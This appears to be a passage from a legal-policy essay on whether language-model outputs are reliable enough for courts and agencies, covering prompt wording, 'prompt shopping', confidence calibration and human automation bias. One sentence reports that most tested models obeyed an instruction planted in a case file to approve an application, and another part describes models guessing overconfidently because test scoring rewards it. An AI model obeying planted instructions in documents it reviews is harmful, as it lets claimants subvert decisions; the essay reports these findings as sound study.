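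*JudgeSense* (2026) uses 880 items to test whether a model evaluating text returns the same verdict when the same request is worded differently. It corrects for the model's ordinary inconsistency by comparing the result with how often the model agrees with itself when the wording is unchanged. Across 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Agreement fell most for ratings on an ordered scale, which is a reason for caution about asking a model to score a grant application from 1 to 5.

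### Hardship stories and loaded descriptions

Models do better on a test of whether emotional details change their decisions. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions with explicit rules in healthcare, finance and education. In one, a homeowner wanted to refinance a mortgage, but her credit score was 672 and the rule required 680. Some versions of the file added a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger, while others added a passage of about the same length on an irrelevant subject, such as a botanical garden. The right decision in both cases was to refuse.

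The hardship stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins measured the effect with Cohen's *h*, which expresses the difference between two proportions. They report an *h* of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. If half of applicants succeed with a neutral file, an *h* of 0.003 would raise the share to 50.15 percent, while an *h* of 0.3 would raise it to about 65 percent and an *h* of 0.8 to about 86 percent. The models usually responded correctly when the researchers changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score to 700, so they weren't simply ignoring the file.

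This is an advantage over human officials, and it fits Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded a defendant's likability. The human figures come from other experiments, so the comparison is approximate. Chun and Elkins also limit their claim to tasks where the rules are explicit and the story contains no relevant evidence, whereas in an asylum claim the distressing part of the story is often the evidence.

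The researchers also inserted a direct instruction to approve the application regardless, and seven of the eight models followed it. This result should worry anyone who lets claimants upload documents.

Outside rule-bound decisions, emotional tone can matter a great deal. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. The odds of a changed verdict were 18 times as high after adding a sentiment-based cue as after adding a neutral note. If the neutral note changed 2 percent of verdicts, the sentiment cue would change about 27 percent. These weren't legal tasks, but reading two competing expert reports seems closer to choosing between two responses than to checking a credit score.

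How someone characterizes the facts may affect an AI model's decision more than how vividly they describe the options. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded scenarios, including U.S. Supreme Court cases, in ways meant to leave the facts unchanged. One type of rewording emphasized particular values, for example by changing "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate." On the Supreme Court cases, this changed 40 to 49 percent of three models' decisions, compared with roughly 19 to 25 percent for ordinary paraphrases. More vivid descriptions of the options changed 8 to 10 percent, no more than paraphrasing did.

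The models in that comparison were small, though Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger ones. The rewriting also favored whichever option the model had originally rejected, so the figures show what an advocate could achieve deliberately. It is also debatable whether the facts stayed the same, since a reader could reasonably think that a harmful ideology and a contested idea differ. Lawyers routinely argue about such descriptions, but a problem arises when the model receives only one side's description.

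Status can also influence a model. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models from 2025 short cases that differed in one irrelevant detail and compared the results with earlier studies of people:

| Detail that changed | Effect in models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious company as defendant, not an ordinary one | Awards 1.6 to 3.0 times as high | 3.0 times as high |
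| Classmate broke the student's iPad | Moral character rated 0.5 to 1.9 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 points higher |
| Expert witness from a state university, not an Ivy League one | Likelihood of a death sentence rated 0.1 to 0.6 points higher out of 10 | 1.5 points higher |

Prestige mostly influenced the models' assessments less than it influenced people's, but the models favored victims at least as much as people did. The study was small, with ten usable answers per prompt, and some models refused some questions. It does not support a general claim that models are free of human biases, or that they share all of them.

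### Why format can matter when sympathy doesn't

A model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing their scores. It may have learned a slight preference for "yes," for the first option in a list, or for agreeing with a statement, and that preference has nothing to do with the case. Suppose it adds or subtracts 1 from the difference between the two scores, depending on the format. With the formula for sampling at temperature 1, the probability of a conclusion in favor of coverage would be:

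| | Format favors coverage | Format favors refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case (facts add 6 in favor of coverage) | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Close case (facts add 0.5) | 82% | 38% |

The same preference hardly affects the answer in the clear case but changes which answer is more likely in the close one. This is a simplification, because a model doesn't process the facts and the format separately, but it helps explain how the findings fit together. If a rule requires a score of 680, an application at 672 is a clear case, and a sad story does little to change that. No comparable rule settles whether a trampoline is landscaping, so small preferences can affect the answer more.

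Training probably contributes as well, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, including explicit rules. Chun and Elkins found that a model without this training failed to keep to the decision procedure in 68 percent of its responses, compared with 0.2 percent for trained models. That training can lead a model to disregard a hardship story, but the form of a question is part of the instruction. An agency therefore can't infer that the order of the options won't affect a model's answer just because a sympathetic story doesn't.

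### What else is in the file

Officials often give a model background material along with the question, and the label on that material can change what the model checks. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to review answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The models always saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. In some tests, they also saw a line from an incomplete record that listed the replaced standard as still in force.

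| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught when the record was added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Relying on an official record is reasonable, and a busy clerk might do the same. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The record's effect also depended on how it was presented. When the researchers labeled the same line as an unverified note, or warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models caught most of the outdated citations that the record had led them to miss. They also wrongly flagged more standards that were still in force. Regulations and contracts change much as technical standards do, so an agency should test its model with the actual gaps in its own records.

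Past decisions can have a similar influence. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave seven current models earlier cases along with new requests to decide under written rules. Four of the models shifted their decisions toward the recorded outcomes of the earlier cases. The shift was 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and an instruction reduced but did not eliminate it. The study detected no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models. If an agency's old decisions were too harsh, a susceptible model could make new ones too harsh as well, even though the written rules had not changed.

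Forensic examiners have a related weakness, since irrelevant information about an investigation can change what they see in a fingerprint. In both cases, part of the remedy is for whoever prepares the file to leave out information that isn't relevant to the decision.

### Choosing the wording that wins

Sensitivity to wording is most dangerous when a party can reword its prompt and file only the answer it likes, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping." Suppose that only 20 percent of the reasonable ways to ask whether a worker's injury predated his accident produce an answer that favors the insurer. If the insurer tries *n* wordings independently, its chance of getting at least one favorable answer is

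1 − (1 − 0.20)^n

With ten tries:

1 − 0.80^10 = 0.89

An insurer that tries ten randomly chosen wordings of a question has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one favorable answer to file, even if only one in five wordings favors it. The chance is 67 percent with five tries and 99 percent with 20. If only 5 percent of wordings favored the insurer, 20 tries would still succeed 64 percent of the time.

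Real attempts aren't fully independent. Ten nearly identical questions may all get the same answer, which would lower the insurer's chances. But a lawyer can also learn from failed attempts which phrases help, and do better than the formula predicts.

The calculation also shows that a selected answer is weak evidence. Suppose the model reaches the right conclusion with 80 percent of wordings, whichever side is right. If the insurer asks once, with a wording it chose beforehand, it gets a favorable answer 80 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. A favorable answer is therefore four times as likely if the insurer is right as if it is wrong. A judge who had thought the two sides equally likely to be right should now think there is an 80 percent chance that the insurer is right.

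If the insurer instead tries ten wordings and files the best answer, it will have a favorable one almost every time when it is right and 89 percent of the time when it is wrong. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.12, so the judge should raise the probability that the insurer is right only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The model, the filed question and the answer may be identical in both situations, which differ only in the nine attempts the judge never saw.

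Lawyers already shop for human experts, and the law tolerates it to some extent. But finding and interviewing ten doctors takes weeks and costs a lot of money, and a doctor who cares about her reputation won't say just anything. With a model, a lawyer can try ten prompts in a few minutes. The other side can do the same and may file a printout with the opposite answer. The judge would then at least know that wording matters, but she couldn't tell from two selected answers whether the model usually favors one side.

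### Fixing the questions and reporting every run

The simplest protection is for the party to choose its wordings before it sees any answers. The insurer could send the worker's lawyer a list of 20 questions, along with the documents, model version and settings it plans to use. The lawyer could object to a loaded question or add her own. The list should include both "did the injury exist before the accident?" and "was the injury new?", and any question that offers options should also be asked with the options in reverse order.

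The parties won't always agree on which questions mean the same thing. Whether an accident *caused* an injury and whether it *contributed* to one may be different legal questions with different right answers, in which case a model that distinguishes them is working properly. It is better for the parties to argue about this before the model is run, because afterward each side will know which wording helps it.

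The insurer should then disclose every run, including refusals and answers that it considers mistakes. A lawyer may reasonably object that a complete log of her early experiments with a chatbot would reveal her strategy. If the evidence consists only of new runs on a list of prompts that both sides helped to write, the court has less need to see what she tried in private, because she can no longer choose the wording that gives her the best answer. If she wants to file an answer to a prompt she wrote alone, she should have to disclose all the attempts that led to it, because a bare statement that the prompt is "representative" would be hard to check.

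Finally, the insurer should report separately how much the answers varied when the same question was repeated and when it was reworded. Suppose it runs each of the 20 versions of the question five times, and 70 of the 100 answers favor it. If most versions produced a mixture of answers, the model often answers the same question inconsistently, and the judge should give the result little weight. If 14 versions always produced answers in the insurer's favor and six never did, the judge should look at what the six have in common. They might contain a confusing double negative or be the only ones that mention an important scan.

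Repeated answers from one model show how that model varies, which may have little to do with how people differ. The 70 percent does not measure the probability that the insurer is right or, in a dispute over ordinary meaning, the share of English speakers who agree with the insurer's interpretation.

For amounts of money, the report should give the range as well as the average. In Liu's discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced awards from $20 million to $325 million. A party that filed only one of those figures, or only their average, would hide that spread, which is the most useful result of the runs.

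Even if all 20 wordings produce answers that favor the insurer, other wordings might not. If the 20 are a fair sample of the reasonable ways to ask the question, the formula for error-free tests gives an upper limit of about 14 percent for the share of other wordings that might not. Running each question 50 times instead of five wouldn't lower that limit, because it would add no new wordings. Agreement among the answers also wouldn't show that they are correct.

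A check of this kind is still worth requiring because a hundred runs on the disputed file usually cost less than an hour of a lawyer's time and, unlike a study of error rates, don't require known correct answers. If harmless changes in wording reverse the conclusion, the judge has a good reason to exclude it without waiting for a larger study. If the conclusion holds, the party offering it must still show that the model is usually right about questions of that kind.

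## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A language model can also estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. Suppose the insurer's printout contains the conclusion that the worker's back injury existed before his accident, followed by "confidence: 90 percent." That figure is useful to the judge if the model is right about 90 percent of the time when it gives it. If the model is right only 75 percent of the time in those cases, the figure makes the printout more persuasive than it should be. Nobody can tell which is true from a single answer, because calibration can only be measured over many answers.

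### Measuring the gap

Suppose a tester gives the model 200 old files with known answers and sorts the results by confidence:

| Confidence given | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

(100/200) × 15 + (100/200) × 2 = 8.5 points

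Some of that could be luck, since even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely get exactly 90 out of 100 right. With groups of this size, such a model's expected calibration error would average about 3 points. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports calibration error as a multiple of what chance alone would produce. Here, that multiple is nearly three. Chance could easily explain the 2-point gap but is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

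*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that attached its overall accuracy to every answer would have an error of zero on this measure, but its confidence would not help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. The model in the table was right on 133 of 200 files, so it would have zero error if it stated 66.5 percent confidence in every answer.

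The Brier score avoids this problem. For each answer, it takes the difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y* (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), squares it, and averages the results:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90 percent confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The 200 answers in the table average 0.227. If the model had given 66.5 percent every time, the average would be 0.223, and if it had given 75 and 58 percent instead of 90 and 60, it would be 0.216. The score ranks these correctly, but the differences are so small that a judge would learn more from the table.

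### When the average hides a group

Suppose an agency's model reports 80 percent confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question on each of 1,000 asylum files, and is right on 800 of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but not for each language group. It is right on 747 of the 900 files in English (83 percent) but only 53 of the 100 in other languages. An applicant whose documents are in Tigrinya gets an answer with the same 80 percent confidence, even though the model does barely better than a coin flip on files that aren't in English.

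The measured differences between languages are usually smaller than that. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Confidence fell by less than accuracy in 301 of the 325 model-language pairs, including every model in Arabic, Swahili and Thai. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a study of chatbots, found that 18 percent of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11 percent in English.

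Calibration also varies with the type of question. Sharma and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on invented office tasks such as sorting support tickets and spotting phishing emails. Jev was underconfident on most of them but overconfident when it had to judge whether a request had a harmful purpose. A correction that raised its confidence on every task would have made its overconfidence on that one worse. An insurer therefore can't apply a calibration figure for reading contracts to reading medical files.

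### Where the number comes from

A 90 percent confidence figure on a printout may mean one of several things. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes," software may be able to read the probability that the model assigned to it. This works less well for longer answers. A model that values a house at $410,000 may also have given some probability to "$412,000" and "about $410,000," so a low probability for the exact wording doesn't mean that the valuation is doubtful.

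The probability can also be misleadingly high. If the model has already written "therefore the answer is C," the next token is almost certain to be C, even if the reasoning was bad. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare internal probabilities with stated ones.

The model can instead state a percentage, which it generates in the same way as the rest of its text. Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5 percent in 91 percent of their answers on one test, as people tend to do. Even so, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the internal probabilities in the three models where the two could be compared.

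One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and report 90 percent if nine of the answers agree. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but the answers can agree and still be wrong.

Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give quite different figures for the same answer, so validating one method does not validate the others. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found persistent disagreement between stated confidence and internal probabilities.

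### Why models become overconfident

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. If the model consistently gave too much probability to some kind of continuation, lowering that probability would reduce its prediction error, and training adjusts the model to reduce that error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), with GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing answers that score well.

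Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know." If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will therefore tend to choose ones that guess.

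They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, with penalties for wrong answers. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have received for declining every question.

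This theory explains guessing better than it explains false percentages. A model could guess and accurately state 20 percent confidence in its guess without losing marks on the tests. Another possible cause, which Michael and colleagues mention, is that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

### Measurements on legal questions

The best recent legal test, in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), uses excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these." Lawyers checking citations often face this situation, because the cited case may not support the point at all.

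In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence along with its answers. When no statement was right, it picked one 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 percent in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 for two decision models. In the main test, six language models picked a wrong statement in 38 to 86 percent of items with no right statement.

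Demir tested mostly inexpensive models and gave them little or no time to reason, so the strongest current models may do better. But an agency with a million documents is likely to use inexpensive models with short reasoning times.

In a smaller study, chatbots remained highly confident on questions where the law had changed, even though they made many errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026 on 60 short disputes in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Ten of the disputes involved a remedy that a 2018 amendment had made much easier to obtain. On those ten, ChatGPT's accuracy was 70 percent, Perplexity's was 60 percent and Meta AI's was 50 percent, but the models' average confidence stayed around 9. Over all 60 disputes, ChatGPT gave four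 wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9, Perplexity gave nine and Meta AI gave 19.

A confidence score of 9 out of 10 isn't quite a claim to be right 90 percent of the time. The models were also prompted to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which probably led them to express less doubt, and ten disputes is a very small sample. The pattern is still worrying, because a reader who doesn't know about an amendment would depend on a low confidence score as a sign that the verdict might be wrong.

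### Hard questions and missing evidence

Michael and colleagues ran a larger study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and published their plan before collecting the data. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while their accuracy averaged 79 percent. Stated confidence was too high on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test, and too low on easy science and reading questions.

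To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, but their actual chance of success was under 10 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81 percent and their actual chance of success was 92 percent. Models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of about 4 points on this test, compared with 15 for the others.

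People, like models, are less well calibrated on hard cases than on easy ones. This is a particular problem for courts because parties tend to settle easy disputes and litigate hard ones. If an insurer measures a model's calibration on all of its claims, most of which will be routine, the result will probably look better than the model's calibration on the few that reach a judge.

Some newer models are well calibrated, at least outside the law. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored about the same, 0.105. A model that guessed at random and gave 25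 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same company, so a vendor that switches to a smaller, cheaper model may make its confidence figures much worse.

A model that is well calibrated on complete files may not lower its confidence when evidence is missing. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the priority of a support ticket depended partly on what kind of customer had sent it. When they deleted the line giving the customer type, two priority levels fit the ticket equally well. The model, Jev, should then have given each about 50 percent, but it gave its first choice 89 percent on average.

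Contradictory evidence also made older models overconfident. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems with misleading explanations attached. It answered 2 percent correctly, with an average confidence of 93 percent. Current models are much better at mathematics, but missing scans and mistaken doctor's notes are common in compensation claims, so it is worth testing how models handle them.

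### Correcting the number

With a table like the one above, a tester can most simply correct the model's stated confidence by replacing it with the measured accuracy. When the model's stated confidence is 90 percent, for example, the printout reports 75 percent. A tester with access to the internal probabilities can use temperature scaling, which adjusts them with the same formula as the sampling temperature, using a value chosen on test cases. A value above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. Neither method changes the model's answers.

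The confidence correction has to suit the cases it is applied to. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* chose a separate temperature for each language, using 500 labeled items per language, and reduced calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Reusing the English temperature for the other languages made the models underconfident by about 2 points.

Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that rewarded justified confidence and penalized overconfident mistakes left the model just as accurate but made it uncertain in many cases where it had been confidently wrong. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities, which cut its calibration error from 50 points to 2.5. A law firm could run that model on its own computers without sending client files to anyone, but the model also learned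 Jev's mistakes.

### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Users who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question twice and discard the answer if the responses disagree. In the experiment with short factual questions, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of questions and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent.

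A second model can serve the same purpose. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice only when a decision model independently made the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but the share of items sent to a person even though a right statement was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Jev was the most cautious model in the study when used alone, and it made no choice on 26 percent of the items that had a right answer.

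Whether it is worth sending uncertain cases to people depends on who does the extra work. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, recommend that anyone who plans to do this report both calibration on cases not used to tune the system and the number of cases people can review. If an agency's threshold sends 30,000 files a year to officials who have time for 10,000, the agency will be under pressure to lower the threshold.

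*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of predicting court judgments, describes conformal methods. These use cases with known answers to find a cutoff that guarantees an error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent, among the answers that remain. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. An amendment like the one in India would break it, and the software could not detect the problem.

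### What a court can do with "80 percent likely"

Suppose the insurer's model is well calibrated and gives an 80 percent chance that the injury is old. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its version is more likely than not, so 80 percent seems to be more than enough. (Rule 702 applies the same phrase only to reliability, so a well-calibrated 30 percent could be perfectly admissible.)

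Whether a stated confidence of 80 percent matches accuracy depends on the cases used to test it. Suppose a tester used 1,000 files, half with old injuries and half with new ones. The model gave an 80 percent probability that the injury was old in 120 of the files with old injuries and 30 of those with new ones. Of these 150 files, 120 had old injuries, which is 80 percent, so the model's figure is perfectly calibrated in this test.

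If only 20 percent of the insurer's real claims involve old injuries, 1,000 claims will include 200 old injuries and 800 new ones. If the model behaves as it did in the test, it will give an 80 percent chance that the injury is old in 48 claims of each kind. Only half of the claims marked "80 percent" will involve old injuries, so the insurer hasn't shown that its version is more likely than not.

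The likelihood ratio, which DNA software reports, stays the same in both settings:

LR = (120/500) / (30/500) = 4

The model gives this figure four times as often when the injury is old as when it is new. In the test, the odds that an injury was old were even before anyone consulted the model, so this figure raised them to 4 to 1. Among the real claims, the odds started at 1 to 4, so the same figure raised them only to even.

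Many forensic scientists have moved from claims of certainty towards likelihood ratios, largely because an examiner who declares that a hair came from the defendant is also implicitly judging everything else in the case, including how many other people could have left it. A likelihood ratio covers only what the examiner studied. The court decides what the odds were before that evidence, and it may have good reasons not to use a base rate at all. For example, a worker can fairly object to losing his claim because injuries like his are usually old.

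The likelihood ratio of four comes from the numbers 120 and 30, which were measured in a test and would change if the real files had worse scans. A judge who has already formed a view from the medical file also shouldn't multiply her odds by four, because the model's answer comes from the same documents and she would be counting them twice.

Agencies usually make many decisions of the same kind, so they can think about thresholds more directly. If an agency refuses every claim that a well-calibrated model marks as 80 percent likely to be invalid, one in five of those refusals will be wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad it is to refuse a valid claim compared with paying an invalid one. If it is three times as bad, the agency should refuse only claims marked above 75 percent, by the same calculation as for the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. If it is nine times as bad,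 the threshold rises to 90 percent.

### What a party should have to show

A model's confidence percentage is a claim about how often the model is right. Rule 702 already requires enough data to support such a claim, so courts don't need a new rule for confidence figures. An untested "90 percent" has the same flaw as the probabilities FBI hair examiners gave juries, which had no data behind them.

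The insurer should explain how it obtained the confidence figure, including the prompt if the model stated the figure, and should have used the same method in its tests. It should produce a table showing how many answers fell into each range of confidence and how many of those were right. The test files should be of the same kind as the worker's and different from any used to correct the figures. A single calibration error for the whole product isn't enough, because a much better average could hide the 15-point gap in the first table.

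The table needs enough answers at the confidence levels that matter. For example, the insurer needs roughly 250 answers given with 80 percent confidence to measure their accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. It should report results separately for disputed and routine claims, and for any language or type of injury that the case involves. Some of these groups will be too small to give a precise result, and for those the insurer should report the wide range of uncertainty instead of relying on the overall average.

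The worker's lawyer can do an easier check by rerunning the model without the scan on which its conclusion depends. If the model still gives 90 percent, its confidence in this case has little to do with the evidence.

Many parties won't be able to afford a full calibration study, and excluding every conclusion without one would be too strict. If a model has a good error rate but useless confidence figures, the judge can admit the conclusion with its measured error rate and have the insurer remove the confidence percentage before the jury sees the printout.

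## Whether human review catches the errors

Even if the insurer has measured its model's error rate, the model will still be wrong about some workers, and somebody has to catch those errors. An expert who vouches for the model's conclusion could check it against the medical file. The worker's lawyer could challenge it, and jurors who have heard a warning about AI could discount it. If the dispute goes to an agency instead, an official could refuse to sign off on it.

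All of these people can fail in two ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own checking should have led them to reject it. The other is ignoring good advice. A fair test of human review has to measure both, because a reviewer can avoid the first mistake by always disagreeing with the model and the second by always agreeing.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

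*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could control the share that were correct, which ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

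The caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent of the questions right. The average was 57 percent with the least accurate chatbots and 76 percent with the most accurate ones, so even a poor chatbot helped overall. But a wrong suggestion did a lot of damage, as the results for the 35 questions that sometimes came with one show:

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
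|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Automation bias is clearest on the easy questions. Most caseworkers could answer these alone, but most got them wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion. On the hard questions, they rejected about a third of the correct suggestions, even though they would usually have been wrong without help.

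The table also gives a rough idea of how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right on a share *q* of the easy questions, the caseworkers' accuracy will be

0.85q + 0.30(1 − q)

This exceeds the 75 percent they scored alone only if *q* is above about 82 percent. On the hard questions, a chatbot that was right one time in six would be enough to improve on their score alone. Four easy questions are too few to set a precise threshold, but an agency should expect a model to do the most harm on questions its staff already answer well.

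The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Caseworkers with more years of experience did little better.

That last result is evidence against relying on an expert's signature alone. It may not apply fully to a back surgeon, who knows her subject much better than these caseworkers knew food stamp rules (only 4 percent said they were very familiar with the material). Still, a court should ask what the surgeon checked as well as how long she has practiced.

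### Warning the judge or jury

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings to make up for a system that nobody in the courtroom could examine. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated it.

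The court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to warn the judge that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised questions about whether it overstated the risk posed by minority offenders, and that it needed regular monitoring and updating.

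Those were good reasons for caution, but a judge who knows that the program might overstate some people's risk still doesn't know whether Loomis was one of them or how far to adjust his score. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research that found limited evidence that warnings about AI are effective and some risk that they reduce trust in accurate advice.

Jurors would face the same difficulty under the draft note to Rule 707, which suggests telling them not to assume that machine output is reliable. In a 2006 meta-analysis of a related instruction, Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that telling jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence did not fully remove its effect on their verdicts, although it may help if the judge explains why. Discounting evidence may be harder than disregarding it, because jurors have to decide how much to discount. A specific error rate, such as "this model wrongly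 classified an injury as old in 12 of 100 similar files", would be more useful to them than a reminder that machines make mistakes.

### A randomized trial of a bail score

The trial judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people can't easily tell how much a number influenced them. A year after the ruling, another Wisconsin court began an experiment that could measure this influence.

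In Dane County, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner a risk assessment called the PSA in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. The PSA uses the person's age and nine facts about the charges and criminal history to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Another formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, and neither step uses a language model.

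*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 of the early cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when they did not see it and about 75 percent of the time when they did. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so an agency that knew only the second figure might overestimate how much its staff deferred to the score.

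It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each group, 750 of every 1,000 people would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of those people without the score and to 590 with it, so they demand bail unnecessarily from 150 people without the score and 160 with it. Researchers can count the 600 and the 590 but not the 750. The difference of 10 is the same whatever that third number is.

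Using this method, the researchers found that the recommendations made no significant difference to the commissioners' accuracy. Following the PSA every time would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the commissioners, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. So the commissioners were right to be skeptical of the PSA overall, but seeing the score did not make them better at choosing when to depart from it.

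The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the assessment, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But across all cases, 28 percent of people in the assessment group committed a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

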